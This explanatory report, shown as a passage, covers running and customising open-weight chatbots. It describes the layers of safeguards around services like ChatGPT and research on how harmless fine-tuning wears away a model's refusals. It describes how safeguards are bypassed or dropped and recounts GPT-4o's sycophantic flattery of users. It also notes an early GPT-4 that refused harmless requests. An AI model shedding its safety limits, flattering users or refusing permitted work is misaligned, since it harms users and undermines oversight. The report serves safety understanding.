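Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round. In a simple scheme, it divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block a scale s, and replaces each weight with s times a whole number from −8 to 7. If s is 0.1, the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.04 and 0.70 become 0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0.7, and for these weights the file stores only 3, −1, 0 and 7. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the 8-billion-parameter model to 4.5 GB. The conversation also takes some memory, but a laptop with 16 GB can comfortably hold both.

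Smaller weights also make replies faster. To produce each token, the computer has to read nearly all of this model's weights from memory. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second can therefore produce at most about 6 tokens a second with the 16-bit version and 25 with the 4-bit one.

Rounding can make a model less accurate, but quantized models usually remain good enough for most practical purposes, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. Some developers go as low as 1.58 bits per weight, so each weight takes one of only three values (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists a 1-bit model with 27 billion parameters that takes up 3.9 GB and produces about 44 tokens a second on a laptop. A model rounded this heavily may well have lost more ability than a 4-bit one.

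Developers can combine the two techniques by quantizing the frozen weights and training only the thin matrices at higher precision. They can then fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on a single gaming graphics card.

### What a character prompt can and cannot add

Writing a character prompt is even cheaper because it needs no training, and the deployer can change the character's history or way of speaking in minutes.

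The prompt can only draw on what the weights already make possible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, from trillions of tokens. A model trained on very little slang from 1950s Liverpool dockers will produce a generic imitation when prompted for it. The deployer can paste in examples or facts, but the model can use them only while they stay in its context. A prompt also leaves safety training in place, so the model may break character to refuse.

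Hu and colleagues similarly objected that adapting a model by training a special prefix instead of its weights leaves less of the context for the task. A written prompt also takes up context. A 500-token prompt would have filled about a quarter of GPT-3's context, but it is a trivial share of the hundreds of thousands of tokens that many current models accept. They also noted that fine-tuning GPT-3 worked significantly better than putting a few examples in the prompt. Newer models follow instructions much better than GPT-3 did, so a prompt probably achieves more today. Fine-tuning still works better when the voice depends on many small habits that nobody has managed to write down.

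### Running the finished chatbot

Until a few years ago, running a downloaded model took some programming. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio now download a model and open a chat window. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, published by Mozilla's AI company, explains that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters are meant to run on consumer graphics cards or even ordinary processors. If a model is too big for the graphics card, some programs can keep part of it in the computer's main memory, but it then runs more slowly. Recent Apple computers avoid this split because their graphics and main processors share the same memory.

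People who download models mostly choose small ones. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese report on an earlier Hugging Face survey, says that among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. Many of the smallest are components of search engines and other software rather than chatbots, so a typical chatbot is larger than these figures suggest.

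Someone whose computer is too weak for fine-tuning can do it on a data-centre chip rented by the hour, then download the result and stop paying. Renting enough chips to run a leading model is much more expensive. The 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least eighteen chips with 80 GB of memory each. At $3 per chip per hour, they would cost at least $54 an hour, even when no one is using the model.

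Using a model that a company already runs for many customers is cheaper. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing a model's weights allows other organisations to host it. 凤凰网 gives a price of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. At 200 tokens a reply, $4.40 pays for 5,000 replies, not counting the charge for input. However, the hosting company can set its own terms of use, so the deployer has less freedom than with a model on their own machine.

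### How far open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index that Raschka uses, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. A proprietary model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Kimi was released, and it grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

Averages that include this waiting time are somewhat longer. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with earlier proprietary ones on each day from January to late May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. It counted an open-weight model as caught up once the proprietary model was no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model had been required to score strictly higher, the lag would have been six months. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a lag of 4.4 months, and the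 Hugging Face survey that 凤凰网 describes gives a range of two to five months.

The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for hacking and other cybersecurity tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

All of these figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The leading companies also have not released some of their strongest models. In November, VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reported that new tests by the firm Artificial Analysis suggested Chinese open-weight models were weaker than previously estimated.

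A chatbot run at home is better compared with models that fit on one graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a top gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier, although small models are especially likely to be tuned for particular tests.

Epoch AI's data also allow a comparison with GPT-4 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a rating of 1,275. Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from March 2025, had 1,363. Under the site's rating system, a lead of 88 points means that people would prefer Gemma's reply about

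1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−88/400)) ≈ 62%

of the time. These votes reward pleasant conversation more than expertise, which makes them a better guide to an entertaining chatbot than a test of coding or hacking.

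## What keeps a service such as ChatGPT within bounds, and which parts can others take over?

Several layers of protection keep ChatGPT within bounds. Some are trained into the model's weights, while others are programs, rules and staff around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes a system card (a document on a model's risks and safeguards), already described both kinds. OpenAI urged other developers to combine them because people could still get prohibited content out of GPT-4 despite its training.

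Since a download contains only the weights, a new deployer has to rebuild the other layers or do without them.

| Layer | In a proprietary service | With a downloaded model | With a self-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The provider removes some kinds of text | The effect stays in the weights | The developer chooses all the text |
| Safety training | Teaches the model to decline or soften some answers | Stays until further training weakens it | None unless the developer adds it |
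| System prompt | The provider's rules outrank the user's | The deployer writes the top-level rules | The deployer writes them, but the model must first learn to obey them |
| External filters | The provider checks requests and replies | None unless the deployer installs one | None unless the deployer installs one |
| Account monitoring | The provider can warn, restrict or ban users | None on a private computer | None on a private computer |
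| Patches and withdrawal | The provider can change the model for everyone at once | Old copies keep working | The developer has full control until they release the weights |

### Pretraining data

Before training GPT-4, OpenAI used classifiers and a list of keywords to find and delete documents in its training data that were likely to contain what it called inappropriate erotic content. It aimed only to reduce the amount of such content, so GPT-4 still learned something about sex from the text that remained.

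This layer holds up better than any other after someone downloads the model. Anyone who wants the model to know the missing text has to train it on that text, because changing a setting won't restore it. That can be a lasting obstacle for some technical subjects, but it is much less of one for a rude tone, which a model can learn from a modest number of examples.

A developer who trains a model from scratch can filter the data in the same way but cannot copy OpenAI's dataset. OpenAI said it used public and licensed data for GPT-4 but withheld how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Providers still disclose little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* names the program that collects text from websites, but describes private datasets from other companies only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". Anthropic has not disclosed the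 training data or methods of Claude Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Casper and colleagues mention several open datasets that can serve as substitutes. Their makers also released their methods for selecting and cleaning the text, so a small developer can start from one of these datasets and change the rules, for example by keeping the swearing and removing the pornography.

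### Safety training in GPT-4

After pretraining, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 to imitate sample answers that people had written. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how much the average rater would like an answer. It then adjusted GPT-4's weights to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. OpenAI could steer the result by telling the raters to favour refusals for certain requests.

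Those instructions left gaps, and the model was sometimes too permissive and sometimes too strict. An early version of GPT-4 gave an overview of how to make a bomb, but refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes because smoking is harmful. The later version refused the bomb request and answered the cigarette question with a health warning and some suggestions, such as duty-free shops.

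OpenAI corrected many of these mistakes with rule-based reward models. In this method, a second copy of GPT-4 reads an answer along with a written marking scheme, and sorts the answer into a category such as

- a refusal in the desired style
- an evasive or rambling refusal
- prohibited content
- a harmless answer that is not a refusal

The category then counts towards the reward. The model is rewarded for refusing a harmful request in the desired style and for properly answering a harmless one. To teach the model where the limit lies, OpenAI also had its models rewrite prohibited requests into acceptable ones that were as similar as possible, and checked that GPT-4 did not refuse those. For instance, a request for a threatening letter to a neighbour could become a request for such a letter in a crime novel.

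OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for prohibited content. On a test that uses snippets of text from the web, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI made these measurements itself, mostly in English and from an American point of view, and warned that its safeguards might misjudge text from other cultures.

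Safety training left most of GPT-4's knowledge in place. The model scored about the same on exams before and after training with human feedback, and OpenAI noted that its potential to produce harmful content remained latent. Models that people can download also keep this potential. Those from large companies usually come with safety training, but further training can weaken or remove it, sometimes by accident.

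Somebody who trains their own model has to supply this layer too. OpenAI published its method and a sample grading rubric, but not the reward models or the training requests. Most of the requests came from people using OpenAI's products, and a hobbyist has no comparable supply. The grader is easier to replace than it was in 2023, because OpenAI used GPT-4 without training it specially for grading, and people can now download models at least as capable.

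A deployer may not want to copy the result exactly, because safety training affects every product built on a model. OpenAI's example was the sentence "I will kill you", which is unacceptable in a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story.

### Training a model to give a safe answer

Refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's intent, which is often unclear. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3, an older OpenAI model, fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about setting off fireworks material but refused a suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

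These OpenAI researchers developed safe-completion training, which judges the answer instead. OpenAI first used it for GPT-5. In the first of two stages, a model receives a request together with OpenAI's written policy on the subject, reasons about the policy and answers. Another model checks the answers and discards unsafe ones. The new model then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone, so that it can apply the policy without having it in the prompt. It learns to choose between a direct answer, general information without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

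In the second stage, the model practises on more requests. One grader scores each answer for safety (s) and another for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods but no instructions. With made-up scores, the rewards might be:

| Answer | Helpfulness, h | Safety, s | Reward, r |
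|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An overview, with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Training therefore makes the model more likely to give the overview. Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total score of zero, however helpful it is. If the user had announced a plan to steal a car, the policy would require the model to politely refuse to give even general information.

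To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They tried both on about 9,000 sensitive requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave unsafe answers less often when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally often otherwise. When they compared GPT-5 with o3, GPT-5's answers were safe 9 percentage points more often for unclear requests and 10 points more often for malicious ones. GPT-5 was also newer and generally more capable, so the training method may explain only part of the difference.

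The researchers' automated scores exaggerate the gain in helpfulness on malicious requests. Their scale ran from 1 to 4 and gave a bare refusal a 1, so a refusal with some safety advice scored higher. The human reviewers' ratings are better evidence. The reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two otherwise identical models on requests related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe and 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons, the refusal model more helpful in 30%, and the two equally helpful in the rest.

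The mistakes also became less serious. An automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions about dangerous biology as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Others can use the formula, but the detailed policies, training requests and graders belong to OpenAI. The formula also works with other rules. A deployer could write a policy that gives profanity a safety score of 1 and threats against real people a score of 0. Training would then favour a rude chatbot that does not threaten anyone.

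Researchers outside OpenAI are also moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a way to keep a model's refusals but make them more explanatory and constructive. It is a form of steering, which changes the numbers passing through a model while it runs, without retraining it. People can try this on a model they have downloaded, but normally not on a proprietary model they reach through an API.

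OpenAI has since made some of the trained limits depend on the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model is trained not to engage in romantic role-play with users known or believed to be under 18, and it has stricter limits for them on sexual content and graphic violence. It can also apply a stricter limit on hacking and biology to accounts that OpenAI considers risky. The model needs information from the service to apply these limits. If someone ran a model with the same training at home, it might not receive that information, such as the user's age.

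### The system prompt

OpenAI writes the instructions at the top of a ChatGPT conversation, and users cannot edit them. According to OpenAI's *Evaluations hub*, when instructions conflict, the company's models rank system messages first, then messages from the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. If a company tells its pirate chatbot to swear but never to use slurs, a user should not be able to cancel the ban on slurs by asking.

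This did not always work with GPT-4. OpenAI showed that a malicious system message could get around some of the model's safeguards. The ranking has become more reliable since then. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, GPT-6 Astra followed those instructions 99.99% of the time.

Whoever runs an open-weight model writes its top-level instructions. If the model has learned to rank instructions, it will give theirs priority, whatever they contain. A company with an edgy chatbot can still use this ranking to control what its customers do with it, while someone running the model alone can change every instruction. A newly pretrained model has no such ranking until its developer teaches it one.

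### External filters

OpenAI ran classifiers alongside GPT-4 to detect content that might break its rules. It also offered several of them to other developers through its Moderation API, so they could check text in their own products. OpenAI used GPT-4 to label examples for new classifiers and to find vague definitions. In one test, it gave GPT-4 definitions of non-sexual text, erotic text and text about sexual acts that would generally be illegal in real life, then asked which definition a sentence met.

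By October 2025, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* listed blocklists, hash-matching and other automated systems among its safeguards. A blocklist contains forbidden items such as words or links. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. It can find copies of abusive images, but it cannot recognise an insult a chatbot has just made up.

OpenAI also has a more elaborate system to stop its models from helping with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons. It used this system with earlier models and updated it for GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier checks every conversation for these subjects. If it detects one, a slower reasoning model analyzes the content and blocks any reply it rates as high-risk.

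In some higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes. If a classifier detects signs that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the reply for another check. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Nobody could simply attach Astra's classifiers to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but anyone with Kimi's weights can read its activations and train a classifier for it.

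A filter can be separate from the model it is used with. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards in some areas. When a user asks Fable about certain subjects, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The switch also affects some harmless requests, which Anthropic accepted, including with the later Fable 5.1, to leave a wider safety margin.

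These newer filters mostly cover subjects such as biology and hacking. The safety training and the older content classifiers probably matter more for a foul-mouthed pirate persona.

A provider can release a filter alongside an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily disable it. The filter works only if the chatbot's software sends text to it and acts on the result, and whoever deploys the model can leave that step out.

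### Account monitoring and bans

OpenAI combined automated checks with human reviewers to find people who misused GPT-4. It could warn, suspend or ban anyone who repeatedly asked for prohibited content. It also investigated unusual traffic, which could reveal kinds of abuse that its classifiers did not yet detect.

Monitoring can uncover a plan that no single message reveals, since someone might ask for one harmless-looking step today and another tomorrow. For Astra, OpenAI combines warning signs from several conversations. It also adjusts the limits depending on the account, with stricter ones for risky accounts and looser ones for vetted professionals. Through the Daybreak Blue programme, which OpenAI is first offering to a limited set of organisations, Astra completed 92% of test requests for code demonstrating that a security flaw can be exploited, compared with 2.4% under the ordinary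 safeguards.

This reduces users' privacy. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A person who runs a model at home does not have to trust anyone with their conversations, but no provider will notice if they are planning a fraud or becoming suicidal.

Some monitoring is possible when another company runs the model. If the pirate chatbot is a public website, its deployer can keep records and ban users. A company that hosts open-weight models for others can do the same with its customers. The original provider usually sees none of this activity. Casper and colleagues add that a model may pass through many developers in different countries, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible for the final product.

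These gaps matter more as more people use open-weight models. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall connects the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models with the limits of safeguards that developers control.

### Patches and withdrawal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This happened partly because OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings.

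OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April. By the next day it had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Users did not have to install anything, because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said users now had an earlier version with more balanced behaviour, and that the company was testing further fixes.

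That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models. Casper and colleagues contrast this release with the GPT-4o update. When they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing existing copies.

If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to flatter users excessively, as the GPT-4o update did, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked Hugging Face to remove the old one. Companies hosting the model could have switched their customers to the new version. But someone with the old file could have kept using it, because they hadn't heard about the problem or liked the flattery.

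Nobody can recall a downloaded model, which is also an advantage for deployers. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anyone who had built a chatbot on either model had to wait or find another, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

A provider must also notice a problem before it can fix it. OpenAI released the sycophantic update to ChatGPT before it understood what was wrong, and some users got bad advice for several days.

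### Adding a filter to a downloaded model

Many deployers of edgy chatbots want some limits. The company behind the pirate chatbot may allow it to swear at customers but not to threaten them, encourage self-harm or write sexual content about children. The company can choose from several filter models that are free to download.

*WildGuard* (2024) introduced an early safety filter that looks for harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals. Meta offers a family of filters called Llama Guard. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, described in its *Technical Report* (2025). The model that checks suspicious conversations with GPT-6 Astra is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, so a small company can get a filter of roughly the same design as one OpenAI uses, but not OpenAI's detailed rules or staff.

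#### Whose rules the filter applies

Most filters learn their rules from labelled examples, and those rules may not suit an edgy chatbot. In one comparison, *WildGuard* asked GPT-4 whether a request should be answered "according to reasonable AI assistant policies". The pirate is meant to produce cruel insults, but a request for one might well fail that test.

Llama Guard sorts unsafe text into categories such as hate and sexual content. A deployer can ignore a whole category, but adjusting the limit within one is harder. A deployer who wants to allow jokes about national stereotypes but block racial abuse would need a filter that can separate the two, because switching off the hate category lets both through.

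The gpt-oss-safeguard models avoid some of this difficulty because the deployer writes the policy. OpenAI trained them to read a policy, reason about it and label content accordingly. The pirate's policy could allow profanity and mockery of the user's clothes but prohibit threats and slurs. The deployer could change the policy in minutes without retraining the model.

Writing a good policy takes more work. When OpenAI used GPT-4 as a classifier, mistaken labels often revealed gaps in the written definitions. A deployer should therefore collect examples on both sides of each limit, label them by hand and compare those labels with the filter's. The filter's reasoning does not always reliably explain a mismatch, since the technical report lists hallucinated reasoning among the models' known problems.

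#### What a filter can miss

The toxicity classifiers that Cheruvu and colleagues tested missed many toxic replies, especially ones that were harmful only in context. A filter model that reads a policy and the whole conversation may do better.

A filter also matters more when the model has no other protection. Suppose that a model's safety training fails on a share m of harmful requests and the filter misses a share f of the harmful replies. If the two fail independently, the share that gets through is

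m × f

For an ordinary chatbot with m = 5% and f = 10%, this is 0.5%. An uncensored model may answer nearly every harmful request, so m is close to 100% and the same filter lets about 10% through, twenty times as much.

The layers do not always fail independently. A request in an unusual dialect might confuse both the model and the filter, and in the worst case 5% would get through even with the first model. OpenAI trains Astra's biology limits separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely. A deployer who uses filters from several companies may get some of the same benefit.

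#### Delay and computing

Both the chatbot and the filter have to process the conversation. If each has 8 billion parameters and the filter reads everything once, the filter roughly doubles the arithmetic. The extra delay can still be short, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. A filter that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" may take a fraction of a second on a graphics card.

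A filter that reasons takes longer. At 50 tokens a second, 200 tokens of reasoning would add four seconds to a reply. The deployer can reduce this by using a fast classifier first, as OpenAI does. If the fast classifier passes on 5% of replies, the average extra delay from the reasoning is

0.05 × 4 seconds = 0.2 seconds

The fast classifier will miss some harmful replies, however, and the slower one will never see them.

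Chatbots usually display each word as they produce it, so the deployer also has to decide when the filter checks the reply. Holding back the whole reply until it has been checked is safer but makes the chatbot feel slow. If the text appears immediately, a user may read a threat before the filter removes it.

Memory is a bigger problem for people who run a chatbot at home. Stored at four bits per weight, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model needs about 10 GB and the larger one about 60 GB, in addition to what the chatbot uses. A gaming graphics card that can barely hold the chatbot will not have room for either, but a smaller filter may fit.

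Customers cannot switch off a filter that runs on the deployer's own server, but if the deployer releases the pirate chatbot as a download, each user can decide whether to keep the filter.

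## Why does further training wear away a model's refusals?

Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that make a model refuse. A developer who only wants to give the model a new tone or skill can therefore remove some of its refusals, even if the training data contain nothing objectionable.

### Harmless training data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how further training wears away refusals in two safety-trained models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They drew up 11 categories, such as malware and fraud, from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses and collected 30 harmful requests for each, 330 in all. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

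They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly pair everyday instructions with helpful answers. LLaVA-Instruct, which they used only with Llama-2, pairs questions about pictures with helpful answers.

| Model | Dataset | Average score before and after | Harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% → 23.9% |
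| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 1.05 → 1.95 | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after.

The models gave top-scoring answers to at most a third of the requests, so they had lost only part of their safety training. The loss was greater for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories in every case, possibly because the companies' safety training had covered them less thoroughly. When the researchers mixed up to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of top-scoring answers was still around 20%, well above its rate before the further training.

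Someone who sets out to remove a model's refusals can get rid of most of them with very little data and money.

### Newer models

The problem persists in more recent models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight of these models, all open-weight chat models, on five harmless datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

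The effect on refusals depended heavily on the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned seven of the models with low-rank adaptation, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions, typically by 22 points. Dolly weakened them in 18 and a set of programming instructions in 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although maths problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Asked how to rob a bank, Llama 3.1 8B refused before fine-tuning and after training on maths problems, but began laying out a plan after training on Alpaca.

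The effect also varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before further training, and with 34% to 59% after training on the three instruction datasets. For Qwen3-32B, compliance rose from 2.1% to between 13% and 22%. Adjusting every weight raised compliance more than low-rank adaptation did, to as much as 84% for Llama 3.1 8B. None of these models had more than 32 billion parameters, and the study's claims do not cover models that reason before answering, so the figures may not apply to a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

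Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contains no odd examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared harmless examples that pulled strongly against the model's safety training, examples that pulled against it least, and examples chosen at random. All three kinds weakened refusals about equally, so cleaning the data would not have prevented the damage. In the worst case, a model that had refused nearly all harmful requests gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples.

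### The opening words of an answer

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to the same requests 68.6% of the time. When they started its answers with the first words of a refusal, this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that "I cannot" rarely comes before detailed instructions, so safety training may need to do little more than make those first words likely.

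To see where safety training had changed the model, the researchers took a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests and compared the safety-trained model's predictions with the base model's at every position in it. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differed, given the request and the answer so far. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far larger over the first few tokens than later on.

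A made-up example shows why this would be fragile. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose a base model has a 0.5 probability of starting to comply with a harmful request and a 0.9 probability of continuing once it has started, which gives a 0.45 probability of a harmful answer. If safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.0009, and the model looks very safe. If harmless fine-tuning then raises the first to 0.2, the total rises to 0.18. Datasets such as Alpaca might well have this effect, because their answers start helping immediately, and the next-token loss trains the model to do the same.

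The usual training methods are likely to teach a model to refuse only at the start of an answer. People who write sample answers don't normally write ones that begin helping with a crime and then stop partway. When a model trains on its own answers, it soon begins nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so it gets almost no practice in stopping later.

Qi and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless datasets, first in the ordinary way and then with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, applied mainly to the first five tokens of each answer.

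| Training data | Harmful answers before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with protected openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Maths problems | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

With protected openings, the model learned to write summaries and queries almost as well as it did without them, but it did somewhat worse on maths (37.4% correct instead of 41.7%). This is good evidence that the opening matters in Llama-2. A Gemma model barely changed under ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so there was little damage for protected openings to prevent.

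Work on newer models fits this explanation. A model might comply more often because it has lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or because the distinction no longer leads to a refusal. Cao and colleagues looked inside the models to find out which. They fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to the activations of each original model so that it separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions and measured how far apart the two groups were:

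d′ = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) ÷ spread of the scores

At the end of the user's request, every fine-tuned version kept at least 97% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, even one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, where the model computes its first word, versions with weakened refusals typically kept only 38%, while versions that still refused kept 87%. So the models can still represent a request as harmful while starting to answer it.

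The probe shows what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The separation at the end of the request also shrank somewhat, to 84%, on requests from sources the researchers had not used to fit the probe. Guo and colleagues tested cause more directly by copying activations between a safety-trained model and its fine-tuned version. They found that the final layers largely controlled whether the model refused or complied. They also restored refusals with a few safety examples, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had erased everything the model had learned about harm.

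Standard safety training has some effect beyond the first few tokens of an answer, and other methods can have much more. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly two forms of safety training suppress the tokens of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, its measure of suppression averages 3.3 for a standard method and 9.0 for one that trains in stages.

### Elasticity

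In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University offer a different explanation. Pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training, and they argue that a fine-tuned model therefore tends to spring back towards its pretraining, which they call elasticity.

Their theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text. With an ideal code, a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so better predictions mean shorter files. The theorem involves three datasets: D₁ for pretraining, D₂ for alignment (which includes safety training), and a small new one, D₃. The size of each is |D|, and γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂. Then

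dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

Adding a little new data shifts the model's fit to its alignment data about k times as much as its fit to its pretraining data. The symbol Θ means that the actual ratio may differ from k by a constant factor, which does not grow with k.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and aligns it on 1 billion. Then

k = 10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 10,000

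If fine-tuning shifted the fit to the pretraining data by 0.00001 bits per token, the fit to the alignment data would shift by roughly 0.1 bits. The model would write just as fluently, but the behavior it learned from the alignment data could change noticeably.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model learns from all three datasets together, whereas real developers use them one after another.
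- The datasets are statistically independent of one another.
- Text consists of only two kinds of token, and the model learns sequences perfectly up to a certain length, which grows with the model's size.
- The probabilities of different sequences follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset.
- D₁ is much larger than D₂, and D₃ is much smaller.

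Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical weakness, but the first assumption seems just as serious, because text used last, during fine-tuning, can affect a model far more than the same text mixed into trillions of other tokens.

The proof also supports the ratio better than the direction of the change. By the paper's definition, a higher γ means shorter files and so a better fit, but the researchers read the rise in γ₁ and γ₂ as a loss of fit. They also drop a term from the calculation of γ₁ that is as large as the ones they keep. Restoring it keeps the ratio at about k, but the fit to the pretraining data gets slightly worse while the fit to the alignment data improves. This happens because unrelated new text makes the whole mixture more even, which helps the smaller dataset. The theorem therefore cannot by itself show that fine-tuning damages safety training.

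In one set of experiments, the researchers saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning and collected each snapshot's answers. They then trained later snapshots on earlier answers, and earlier snapshots on later answers. The first gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). They conclude that models return to old behaviour more easily than they learn new behaviour. However, the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and the earlier snapshots may have written more predictable ones.

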